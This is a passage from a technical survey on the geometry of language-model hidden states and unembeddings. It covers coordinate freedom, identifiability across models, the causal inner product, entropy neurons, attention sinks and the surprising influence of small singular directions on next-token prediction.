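The theorems of Jiang and colleagues, the 2024 theory of possible next tokens, and most theory of neural collapse assume that training can move each context's final hidden state independently of all others. This assumption, usually called the unconstrained features model, makes the mathematics manageable because the loss then depends only on two tables of vectors, one for contexts and one for tokens.

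In a real model, a transformer computes the final hidden state from the text, so changing its weights for one context also affects others. *Structure Before Collapse* shows how much this can matter, using a one-layer model without attention. The model's hidden state is the sum of the input's token embeddings, rescaled to length one. All inputs that contain "dark red" share an embedding, so a gradient step on one of them also changes the hidden states of the others. Under some conditions on the starting weights, the first step makes the hidden states of inputs with shared attributes more similar.

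If this model reaches the lowest possible loss, its hidden states form a simplex. Without the rescaling to length one, training instead produces a lasting semantic geometry. Both versions have a linear readout and a softmax, so those components alone do not determine the final arrangement.

Izzo's separately trained vectors fitted the training frequencies far better than any Pythia model did, so the Pythia models don't reach the arrangement that freely optimized hidden states would. A transformer limited in this way might have more linear features than the theorems predict, because sharing weights encourages it to reuse directions. It might also have fewer, because it can't move every context's hidden state to where the loss would be lower.

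The theorems assume that the final hidden state can move freely, which leaves out every earlier layer, so they don't show whether middle layers store features linearly. The exclusive-or model's middle layer would still store F in a form that no linear probe can read, even if its last layer computed final hidden states that the theorems favour. The theorems also don't cover features that have no effect on the next token. A theory of linear features in the middle layers would have to include the attention and feed-forward weights that read those features, because those weights determine which forms of storage are easy to use.

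## What the predictions fix and what they leave free

Researchers often describe features by the angles between their directions, such as whether two concepts' directions are orthogonal. A model's predictions don't determine these angles, because its final hidden states and token vectors can change together in ways that leave every probability the same.

### Changing coordinates

Take any invertible d × d matrix A. Multiply every final hidden state by A and the unembedding matrix by the inverse of A:

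h′ = Ah and W′ = WA⁻¹, so W′h′ = WA⁻¹Ah = Wh.

If we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix A and replace each token vector w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw, every logit stays the same in every context. Stretching the hidden states along a coordinate therefore shrinks the token vectors along it. This operation changes both the hidden states and the token vectors, whereas adding the same vector to every token vector leaves the hidden states unchanged.

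For example, let A = diag(10,1). The hidden states (1,1) and (1,−1), which are at right angles, become (10,1) and (10,−1), whose cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. In the four-token example, the vector of C changes from (−1,−1) to (−0.1,−1), and its cosine with the vector of B changes from −0.71 to −0.995. Some choice of A can turn any two linearly independent hidden states into any other linearly independent pair, so predictions alone don't fix the angle between them.

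Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such matrices to two small image classifiers. In a handwritten-digit classifier, the logits changed by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error, but the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. Each state's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change overlapped by 0.72 on average (shared neighbours divided by all distinct neighbours in the two lists). That means about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed the same and about 16% changed, not the 28% that Cain gives. The experiment confirms the algebra, but because Cain chose the matrices, it doesn't show how much angles differ between separately trained networks.

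Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measurements by the changes of coordinates that preserve them:

| Changes that preserve the quantity | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | Exact rank, linear decodability, whether two difference vectors are parallel |
| Rotations and uniform rescaling | Cosine similarity, effective rank, nearest neighbours, leading principal components |
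| Rotations only | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering vector |

(A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a hidden state to change the model's behaviour.)

A linearly decodable property remains linearly decodable because the probe can change with the hidden states. If u · h + β recovers a property, then a probe with the weight vector (A⁻¹)ᵀu recovers it from the new hidden states. A probe's weight vector therefore changes as a token vector does, while the difference between two hidden states is multiplied by A. Suppose a probe's weight vector and a difference between hidden states are both (1,1). Under A = diag(10,1), the difference becomes (10,1) and the weight vector becomes (0.1,1). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.20. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on the coordinates.

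The usual way of training probes also depends on the coordinates, because researchers often penalise the squared size of the weights to prevent overfitting. After the first coordinate is stretched tenfold, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 had before, but the penalty is 100 times smaller. Such a probe therefore tends to rely on whatever the hidden states store at a large scale.

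### What narrows the freedom in a real network

The final normalisation rules out some matrices. Its simpler form puts all final hidden states on a sphere stretched along the coordinate axes by its learned weights, and most matrices would tilt this shape into one that the normalisation cannot produce. But diag(10,1) is still possible in a real model, by multiplying the first normalisation weight by ten and dividing the first column of W by ten.

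The predictions leave less freedom to change coordinates before the normalisation than after it. If a change of coordinates altered the relative lengths of residual stream vectors, the normalisation would divide them by different amounts, and the predictions would generally change. Rotations and uniform rescaling preserve both relative lengths and cosines. For a given network, the angles in the residual stream are therefore better defined than the angles between final hidden states.

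The optimiser also narrows the freedom, because its steps depend on the coordinates. If we rewrite an untied model with A = diag(10,1) and continue training at the same learning rate, the predictions are the same at first. But measured in the original coordinates, plain gradient descent moves the first coordinate of every token vector 100 times as far per step, and Adam's first step moves it 10 times as far. The original and rewritten models soon make different predictions, so a training run from a given start leads to a particular geometry.

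Weight decay makes some coordinates cheaper than others. As a simplified case, suppose training penalised the squared entries of both the token vectors and the final hidden states. If both tables have a total of 1 in the first coordinate, stretching the hidden states tenfold raises that coordinate's penalty from 1 + 1 = 2 to 100 + 0.01 = 100.01. Over all invertible matrices, the penalty is lowest when

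WᵀW = HᵀH,

where H has one row for each context. If both tables span all d dimensions, this condition fixes every angle. Real weight decay acts on the weights that produce the hidden states, not on the hidden states themselves, and it often exempts the normalisation weights, so it imposes the condition loosely at best.

Tying the input embeddings to W leaves less freedom, because replacing W by WA⁻¹ also replaces the input embeddings. A rotation still works, since the whole residual stream can rotate with them. With A = diag(10,1), however, the input embeddings would shrink along the first coordinate while the final hidden states have to grow along it. Skip connections carry the embeddings through to the end, so the layers would generally no longer produce the required hidden states.

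The angles in a trained model are therefore real properties of that model, but they come from its training as well as its predictions. Yao and colleagues accept this, and argue that researchers should show an angle is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general than one run.

### When equal predictions imply a linear relation

Apart from the common shift, the predictions often leave only a change of coordinates free at the last layer. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2021 result by Geoffrey Roeder and others about two models with the same width and vocabulary that give the same probabilities in every context. The result requires a diversity condition, under which the final hidden states and the differences between token vectors each span all d dimensions.

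The proof is short. Choose d + 1 tokens whose vectors differ from one of them in d linearly independent ways, and let B be the matrix whose rows are these d differences. Let B̃ be the matrix for the same tokens in the second model, and h̃ its final hidden state. Equal probabilities imply equal log-odds, so in every context

Bh = B̃h̃, and therefore h = B⁻¹B̃h̃.

The matrix B⁻¹B̃ is the same for all contexts. It is also invertible, because otherwise the states h could not span all d dimensions. So a single linear map turns the hidden states of one model into those of the other.

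Without the diversity condition, this can fail. In the earlier example of a three-coordinate model, the unembedding ignores the third coordinate. If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, one version of the model could produce the final hidden states (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) and another could produce (x₁, x₂, 1). Both versions make the same predictions, but the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂ is linearly decodable only in the first, where the third coordinate gives it directly.

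Marconato and colleagues prove that in such cases the linear relation still holds between the parts of the representations that affect the predictions, even when the models have different widths. In the example, these parts lie in the subspace of the first two coordinates. Outside this subspace, the hidden states can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. The subspace has the same size in all models with the same predictions, so the predictions determine its size.

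Under the diversity condition, a linear property belongs either to all models with the same predictions or to none of them. Let s be a text and q the question "Is the text written in English?" Suppose the final hidden state after the text and question together is a linear function of the final hidden state after the text alone, plus a constant:

h(s + q) = Rh(s) + r.

A linear probe on h(s) can then recover the log-odds of "yes" over "no" that the model would give after the question. If h = Mh̃ for a second model, then

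h̃(s + q) = M⁻¹RMh̃(s) + M⁻¹r,

which has the same form. The argument also works in reverse, so no second model can have the property if the first one lacks it. When the diversity condition fails, the result still holds for linear relations that lie within the subspace that affects the predictions.

The predictions also determine whether token differences are parallel. The difference between "queen" and "king" is parallel to that between "woman" and "man" exactly when the log-odds of the first pair are a constant multiple of the log-odds of the second in every context. A circle of weekdays, however, could become an ellipse in another model with the same predictions, though not a line if the diversity condition holds.

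These results explain why models with the same predictions would share their linear properties, but not why any model has those properties. They also require exactly equal predictions, which separately trained models never have. If the log-odds differ by small errors e, the hidden states can depart from a linear relation by B⁻¹e, which can be large in directions along which the token vectors hardly differ. For example, if the token differences have a component of 0.01 along some direction, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds allows a departure of 10 in that direction.

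Marconato and colleagues' theorem for models that may lack diversity guarantees parallel differences only within the subspace that affects the predictions. They also point out, however, that researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the leading principal components of the whole representation. If vectors varied freely outside the subspace, that variation would dominate the plots. So either the diversity condition holds in these models, or the architecture and training algorithm keep the extra variation small.

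### Why the result stops at the last layer

The all-or-none result applies only to final hidden states. In the exclusive-or model described earlier, the property F becomes linearly decodable only after the last layer. A second model could do the same computation before the middle layer and have a last layer that adds nothing. The two models would have identical final hidden states and predictions, but F would be linearly decodable at the middle layer only in the second.

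Marconato and colleagues took part of their definition of linear relations from a 2024 study by Evan Hernandez and others, which found evidence for such relations in the hidden layers of transformers. That evidence may well be sound, but we can't use the theorem to apply it to other models with the same predictions.

The weights leave more freedom in the choice of coordinates inside attention than in the residual stream. Attention depends on queries and keys only through their dot products, so multiplying all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix and all its keys by the inverse transpose doesn't change the head's output. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines between keys are not properties of the function the model computes. Common methods of encoding token positions reduce this freedom but don't remove it. The earlier observation that average queries and keys become aligned during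 BERT's training therefore also depends on the coordinates, because their cosine changes with the coordinates even though their dot product doesn't.

### The causal inner product

The predictions leave the angles open, so *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed choosing them according to meaning, by requiring the directions of causally separable concepts to be orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian.

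In their theory, each concept has two directions. The token direction t is the one that all token differences for the concept share, such as "queen" minus "king" and "reine" minus "roi". The hidden-state direction s is the change in the final hidden state when the context changes this concept and no separable one. The two are related by

s_gender · t_gender > 0 and s_gender · t_language = 0.

Adding s_gender to a hidden state therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". Both relations use a dot product between a hidden-state direction and a token direction, so they hold under any change of coordinates.

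Comparing two token directions requires something more, namely an inner product, which assigns a number to every pair of vectors and so defines lengths and angles. A causal inner product has the form

⟨t, t′⟩ = tᵀMt′,

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length, and the result is zero whenever t and t′ belong to causally separable concepts. Park and colleagues prove that multiplying a concept's token direction by M then gives its hidden-state direction. The proof assumes that every concept has d − 1 others that are separable from it and that together with it span the whole space. For LLaMA-2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, this means 4,095 other concepts.

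To find M, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leaves d numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing them and take the simplest option,

M = Σ⁻¹,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, with every token counted equally.

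Suppose the vectors of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (2,1). The gender direction is (1,0) and the language direction is (1,1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25] and Σ⁻¹ = [4, −4; −4, 8],

with a semicolon between rows. The causal inner product of the two directions is 4 − 4 = 0. Multiplying the gender direction by Σ⁻¹ gives (4,−4), which points along (1,−1). Adding (1,−1) to a hidden state raises the logits of "queen" and "reine" by 1 and leaves those of "king" and "roi" unchanged, as the theory requires.

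The result depends on which tokens the vocabulary contains. If we add a capitalised "King" with the same vector as "king", gender and language become correlated across the tokens. The cosine under the new Σ⁻¹ is then −0.17, although the concepts are as separable as before.

This inner product's main advantage is that it gives the same angles in all models with the same predictions, as long as the token differences span the space. A change of coordinates alters the token directions and the covariance in ways that cancel, and adding the same vector to every token vector has no effect because the covariance subtracts their average. Other inner products share this advantage. For example, using the covariance of the final hidden states as M would make two token directions orthogonal when their log-odds are uncorrelated across contexts. The case for Σ⁻¹ therefore depends on the assumption about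 meaning.

### The original evidence and a criticism

Park and colleagues tested their theory on LLaMA-2 7B. According to their poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, they estimated each token direction by averaging the differences over many word pairs. They found shared directions for various concepts and reported that the causal inner product reflected the relations between concepts. They could also use directions built from word pairs to measure a concept in hidden states and change it. A follow-up by Park and others, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and tested it on more than 900 related concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

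Orthogonality is weak evidence in a space with thousands of dimensions, though. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so unrelated concepts would look orthogonal under many inner products. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* examines both papers and concludes that the orthogonality reported for categories and hierarchies occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. According to Yao and colleagues, part of the objection is that whitening can itself produce orthogonality. Whitening changes coordinates so that the covariance of the token vectors becomes the identity matrix, which turns ordinary angles into causal ones.

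In the extreme case where a vocabulary had only d + 1 tokens and their differences spanned the space, whitening would place the tokens at the corners of a regular simplex. The difference between any two tokens would then be orthogonal to the difference between any other two, whatever the words meant. The effect is weaker in real vocabularies because they are much larger than d. A convincing test still has to compare the real covariance with a meaningless one.

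The theory remains in use. For example, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this inner product to place hidden states and token vectors in a shared space.

### A test across languages

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, made such a comparison. They reasoned that if the causal inner product captures meaning, whitening should make it easier to carry a concept direction from one language to another. They tested 17 models with widths from 896 to 5,120, using 27 concepts from Park and colleagues' word pairs and four pairs of languages. The method has four steps:

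1. Compute a covariance-like matrix from the token vectors of each language, selected by script.
2. Whiten the representations of each language with its own matrix.
3. Find the rotation that best aligns the two whitened spaces.
4. Carry the concept direction across, undo the whitening, and measure its cosine with the direction found in the target language.

As a control, they replaced the true matrix with one that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, and repeated this with five random seeds. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the token vectors along its direction. The control therefore stretches and shrinks the space by the same factors, but in directions unrelated to the vocabulary.

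Across the 68 combinations of model and language pair, alignment with the true matrix beat a rotation without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, and alignment with random eigenvectors beat it in 51.0%. The average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010, respectively, and did not differ significantly in a paired test (p = 0.95).

Whitening beat the plain rotation only half the time, so the results show hardly any benefit to explain. Acharya and colleagues suggest that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions, whatever those directions represent. The test may also have been insensitive, because they added 0.1 to every eigenvalue before whitening, for numerical stability. In a model of width 2,048 whose token vectors have length 1, the eigenvalues average only about 0.0005. The added 0.1 would make most of the true matrix almost the same as the random one, and whitening with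 either would change little.

Even a sensitive version of this test would measure transfer between languages, not whether separable concepts are orthogonal. Transfer could fail because the two languages organise a concept differently, even if the causal inner product were right within each language. Acharya and colleagues also did not subtract the average token vector, so their matrix differs from that of Park and colleagues. Adding the same vector to every token vector therefore changes their matrix, and adding a large one would bring the average token vector close to the direction of the top eigenvector.

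### Where concept directions lie

Acharya and colleagues also ran the words of each pair through the model one at a time, without context, and averaged the differences between their final-layer activations. They then measured where the resulting directions lie relative to the eigenvectors of the token matrix, ordered from high to low variance. For their centre-of-mass measure, they include eigenvectors in that order until these account for half of a direction's squared length, then record the share of token variance these eigenvectors cover. A value near 1 means that much of the direction lies where token vectors hardly vary.

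| Model | Concept directions | Random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.997 | 0.711 | +0.286 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.000 | 0.735 | +0.265 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.792 | +0.116 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.927 | 0.849 | +0.078 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.771 | 0.771 | +0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.738 | 0.748 | −0.010 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 | −0.116 |
| Mean of all 17 models | 0.926 | 0.758 | +0.169 |

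In 14 of the 17 models, concept directions clearly lie further towards the low-variance end than random directions do. Nine of these 14 are Qwen models. The two Llama 3.2 models show no difference, and OLMoE shows the opposite.

Acharya and colleagues nevertheless describe the pattern as present in all 17 models, because a second measure was negative in each. This measure, which compares a direction's squared length with the share of token variance, averaged −0.28. But random directions also score below zero, because they spread evenly over the eigenvectors while the variance is concentrated in the first few. In the Qwen models, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.21.

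This weakens one of the supporting checks. Subtracting the activations of paired words could remove what they share, which might lie mostly in high-variance directions. To rule this out, Acharya and colleagues also examined linear probes and sparse autoencoder features, which don't involve subtraction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored −0.185, but random directions scored −0.175. The autoencoder features scored from −0.19 to −0.28 in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

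Differences between token vectors show the opposite pattern. In four models, the average token differences for the concepts scored between +0.05 and +0.10, compared with −0.07 to −0.12 for random token pairs. Acharya and colleagues call this contrast a dual geometry, and suggest that transformers rotate concepts into low-variance directions as they process text.

The theory of Park and colleagues predicts a contrast of this kind, because it holds that the hidden-state direction is Σ⁻¹ times the token direction, and Σ⁻¹ enlarges the components with low variance. In the example with "king" and "queen", the high-variance eigenvector accounts for 72% of the squared length of the token direction for gender, but only 5% for the hidden-state direction. The second result is therefore compatible with the causal inner product, even though the transfer test gave it no support. The match is loose, however,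 because the model uses the final hidden state after the lone word "queen" to predict what follows "queen", and the token vector of "queen" to predict "queen" itself.

A change of coordinates could also produce the contrast. Suppose token vectors vary equally along two axes and a concept changes the hidden state by (1,1), so half of its squared length lies along each axis. Stretching the hidden states by diag(10,1) and shrinking the token vectors to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. But the token variance along the first axis is now 100 times smaller than along the second, and 99% of the concept's squared length lies along the first. We therefore need to explain why training settles on coordinates in which hidden states are large where token vectors are small. A penalty that balanced the hidden-state and token-vector tables would instead favour coordinates in which both are large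 along the same axes.

Acharya and colleagues propose that low-variance directions let a model change concepts without disturbing grammar. They split each concept direction into its parts along the top and bottom 10% of eigenvectors and added each part to the activations at four layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the low-variance part by 1.8%. The high-variance part also did more damage in two Llama models, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. They chose which strengths to report after seeing the results, and some of those strengths raised perplexity several-fold, so small differences in damage are hard to interpret.

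Classifiers for parts of speech gave similarly mixed evidence. In six of eight models, they did better on the top 10% of directions than on the bottom 10%, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In both Qwen2.5 models, they did worse on the top 10%. Classifiers that used all directions reached 78 to 86%, compared with 55 to 64% for the top 10%, so grammatical information extends well beyond the top directions.

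The study is a preprint. Its concepts are mostly simple contrasts between words, so the pattern may not hold for concepts such as honesty. A direct test of the causal inner product would also measure angles within one language, comparing those between separable concepts with those between directions built from randomly paired words. It would make this comparison with both the true covariance and one with random eigenvectors. If the separable concepts were closer to orthogonal than the random pairs only under the true covariance, that would be evidence that the true covariance captures something about meaning.

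## Directions that the unembedding barely reads

Token vectors hardly vary along many of the concept directions that Acharya and colleagues measured. Changing the final hidden state along these directions also moves the logits least, but recent measurements suggest that all but a few of these directions still matter for the next token.

### What a singular value measures

The singular value decomposition splits the effect of the unembedding into d separate parts, one for each of the perpendicular singular directions v_i. A step of size ε along v_i changes the logits by

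ε σ_i a_i.

Here a_i is a fixed unit vector with V entries, and σ_i is the singular value. The entries of a_i determine which tokens' logits rise and which fall, and σ_i scales the changes. The squared changes in the logits add up to ε²σ_i². Researchers often subtract the average token vector from every row first, which shifts all the logits equally and so leaves the predictions unchanged. The singular directions are then the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the token vectors.

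In the four-token example, the average token vector is already zero. The singular directions are (1,1)/√2, with a singular value of 1.73, and (1,−1)/√2, with a singular value of 1. A step along the first raises the logits of A and B together and lowers the logit of C. A step along the second raises the logit of A and lowers that of B, leaving those of C and D unchanged.

If a singular value is exactly zero, its direction is in the null space, and no step along it changes any logit. A small singular value only weakens the effect, and a longer step can make up for it. A step of length 100 along a direction with singular value 0.01 moves the logits as far as a step of length 1 along a direction with singular value 1.

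Exact null directions should be rare, because tens of thousands of token vectors would all need the same component along such a direction. Some models do have directions that are nearly null. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, the unembedding's singular values drop almost to zero from about the 755th onwards.

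Weilun Xu's *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* reports that the singular values decline more gently in ten newer models. The squared singular values of the bottom 5% of directions averaged 31 to 41% of the mean over all directions, so a step in those directions moves the logits more than half as far as a typical step of the same length. Only the two Qwen models had nearly null directions, two in one and three in the other.

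### Neurons that change confidence

A component in a null direction of W can still affect the prediction if a layer adds it before the final normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues traced this effect to a few neurons in the last feed-forward network, which earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. (Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens.) The mechanism has four steps:

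1. The neuron adds a vector to the residual stream along the nearly null directions.
2. The residual stream vector becomes longer, but its other components stay the same.
3. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by its new, larger scale, which shrinks the other components.
4. The added part has almost no effect on the logits, so the differences between them all shrink by about the same factor.

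Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and the neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so normalisation shrinks the first part to 60% of its former size. Ignoring biases, the tokens keep their ranking, but log-odds of 5 fall to 3, so a token that was 148 times as likely as its rival becomes 20 times as likely.

Stolfo and colleagues first noticed that the entropy neurons had unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. Weight decay penalises large weights, so the neurons probably did something useful. To find out what, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, once with the normalisation scale recomputed and once with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For the entropy neurons, the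 scale accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

One of the strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Small seems to work as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model's top prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In texts that repeated a 100-token sequence, the model became much more confident the second time. Stopping this neuron from rising above its average during the first occurrence reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to a further 70%.

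They also found neurons that change confidence by directly raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens. This suggests the rest of the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

### The spectral tail and attention sinks

Directions with small singular values can also carry signals between layers. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) called the bottom 5% of singular directions "dark" and found that LLaMA-2 uses them mainly for attention sinks. His initial idea was that models might use them to store long-range information without disturbing the next prediction.

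Heads use such sinks because each has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the current and earlier positions. In LLaMA-2 13B, the sink arises as follows:

1. One of the first feed-forward networks writes a very long vector at the first position, almost entirely in the dark directions.
2. The vector stays there through most of the network, much like a massive activation.
3. In later layers, heads that have nothing to retrieve attend to this position. What they copy from it should interfere as little as possible with the prediction.
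4. In the last few layers, the model erases the vector and replaces it with one that predicts the second token.

Cancedda tested the role of the dark directions by removing parts of the residual stream after a chosen layer. In the early layers, the loss stayed high as long as the dark part was missing, even when every other direction was kept. This result alone doesn't show that attention sinks are the reason, since the dark part might also have held information about the text.

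A second experiment distinguished between the two explanations. Cancedda swapped the dark part with the dark part from another text at the same position, instead of deleting it. This scrambles any information about the text but leaves the first position unchanged, because every text starts with the same marker and the first position can't depend on later tokens. After the swap, restoring the original dark part no longer sharply reduced the loss. The sharp reduction returned when Cancedda filtered only the first position.

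The directions just above the dark ones mattered much less. Removing the next 25% of directions after layer 12 while preserving the dark ones raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Without the sinks, generated text often became repetitive, perhaps because attention heads with nothing to retrieve copied from ordinary positions instead.

Other tokens that received a lot of attention also had large dark components from about layer 13 onwards. But their hidden states pointed in different directions from the first token's, so it is unclear whether they were sinks too.

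### Small logit changes with large effects

No attention follows the last layer, so attention sinks can't explain any effect that the dark directions have after it. Xu therefore intervened on the final hidden state in seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, and the 1.7B and 8B base versions of Qwen3. Each model predicted the next token in 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens each.

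Xu sorted the singular directions into twenty bands of equal size and replaced each document's component in the bottom band with the average component over 512 of the documents. This removes the differences between documents in that band. For comparison, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces of the same dimension and rescaled those changes to match the length of the bottom-band changes. Xu held the normalisation scale fixed, so the changes could not affect the output by altering that scale, as entropy neurons do.

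In all ten models, changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes did. Their squared logit distance (the sum of the squared changes in the logits after subtracting the average change) was about 9 to 29% as large. Yet they changed the prediction several times as much, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They replaced the most likely token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes, and raised the loss by 0.17 to 1.23 nats.

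The explanation lies in how the two measures weight pairs of tokens. Let δ_a be the change in the logit of token a. The squared logit distance is

D = (1/V) Σ_{a<b} (δ_a − δ_b)²,

so every pair of tokens in the vocabulary counts equally. The divergence between the old and new predictions is

K = ln Σ_a p_a exp(δ_a) − Σ_a p_a δ_a.

For small changes, K is approximately half the variance of the δ_a, with each token weighted by its probability. A variance can also be written as a sum over pairs, which gives

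K ≈ ½ Σ_{a<b} p_a p_b (δ_a − δ_b)².

A pair of tokens now counts in proportion to the product of their probabilities. Pythia's unembedding has about 50,000 rows and therefore over a billion pairs, nearly all of which include an implausible token. These pairs dominate D but contribute almost nothing to K.

Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the ___". Suppose the model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising the logit of "cup" by ε and lowering that of "glass" by ε gives D = 2ε² and K ≈ ε²/2. Making the same change to two implausible tokens gives the same D, but K is close to zero.

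The four-token example shows how the smallest singular direction can matter most. At h = (3,3), A and B are equally likely and nearly certain between them. The table gives the effect of a step of length 1 along each singular direction:

| Step | Singular value | D | Probability of A | Probability of B | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Along (1,1)/√2 | 1.73 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
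| Along (1,−1)/√2 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.227 |

The step along the smaller singular direction moves the logits less but changes the prediction nearly 50 times as much, because the leading candidates, A and B, differ only along that direction. If C and D were the leading candidates, the larger singular direction, (1,1), would matter more, because C and D differ only along it.

For a small step along a single direction, the singular value cancels from the ratio K/D, which equals half the probability-weighted variance of the entries of a_i. A direction with a small singular value is therefore more influential per unit of logit distance only if trained models also place the differences between competing tokens there.

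### Where competing tokens differ

To check this, Xu took the difference between the vectors of the two most likely tokens in each document and measured how much of its squared length lay in the bottom band. A random direction would have 5% of its squared length there. The pairs of most likely tokens had several times as much, while pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary had less than 5%.

Most of this gap comes from token frequency. The share of the difference in the bottom band was 7 to 11 times as large for pairs of tokens drawn in proportion to their average probability as for pairs drawn uniformly. It was a further 29 to 59% larger for the actual leading pairs. So tokens that models often predict tend to differ along these directions, and the two leading candidates in a particular context differ there somewhat more.

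Two further tests support the explanation. When Xu flattened the predictions by dividing all logits by 8, the bottom band's effect on the prediction fell to 9 to 30% of the random effect. This follows from the formula for K, which gives all pairs nearly equal weight when probabilities are nearly equal. Xu also replaced one document's bottom-band component with that of another document whose top prediction was the first document's second most likely prediction. In nine models, the median replacement closed 15 to 54% of the gap in log-odds between the two documents, beyond what random replacements of the same length achieved. For Qwen3-8B, the result could have been due to chance.

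A possible explanation comes from the neural collapse theory of Zhao and colleagues, in which the logit differences that rule out impossible tokens keep growing during training, while those among possible tokens settle at finite values. If the growing differences occupied the large singular directions, the differences among possible tokens would be left with the small ones. Xu's data fit the claim about the small directions but don't show that the largest directions mainly rule out implausible tokens.

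### How much the small directions matter

The result qualifies the usual interpretation of small singular values without reversing it. In nine of the ten models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band. Over most of the spectrum, the effect per unit of logit distance stayed within about a factor of two of the random value, and only the last few bands stood out.

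The effect also varied widely between documents. In the median document, the bottom-band change raised the loss hardly more than a random change did, and in some models slightly less. The most affected tenth of documents accounted for most of the total. Xu grouped the documents by how much of the difference between their two leading candidates lay in the bottom band. The extra loss appeared only in groups where this share averaged more than 5%.

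Two studies that Xu cites found smaller effects. Hu and others reported in 2026 that removing the bottom 5% of directions preserved the rankings of the top tokens, and Joshi and others found in 2025 that removing 5 to 15% barely changed task accuracy. When Xu repeated Hu's removal in Llama-3.1-8B, the top token stayed first in only 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length. Xu's prompts and scoring differed from Hu's, which may explain the disagreement. Task accuracy can also stay the same while many probabilities change.

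The nearly null directions in the Qwen models behave differently from the rest of the bottom band, where singular values are small but not close to zero. When Xu excluded the nearly null directions, the effect on the prediction rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times that of random changes in Qwen3-8B, and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in Qwen3-1.7B. Those directions had added length to the change without affecting the logits much.

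A change of coordinates could in principle make any direction's singular value small, because stretching the hidden states along that direction shrinks the token vectors along it. Xu limits this freedom by including the learned normalisation weights in the unembedding matrix. The directions are then defined for the normalised vector before it is multiplied by those weights, where angles are better defined. The comparison still uses artificial hidden states, which might never arise from real text.

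Final hidden states also vary more in the bottom band than you would expect from its small singular values. In eight models, replacing a document's component in this band produced a change with 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of the random changes before rescaling. As a result, the bottom band in Llama-3.1-8B moved the logits slightly more than an average random subspace did.

The practical consequence is clearest in compression, where a common method discards the directions with the smallest singular values. Discarding the bottom 20% raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than discarding random directions. When Xu ranked the same directions by their estimated effect on predictions, the loss rose by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than with random directions. Methods that also considered how much the hidden states vary along each direction usually did better still, so singular value alone is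 a poor guide to which directions to discard.

Xu points out that under the causal inner product, the squared length of a change in the hidden state is D divided by V. This measure therefore also counts all tokens equally, and two hidden states can be close by it but lead to different predictions.

### How many directions the next token uses

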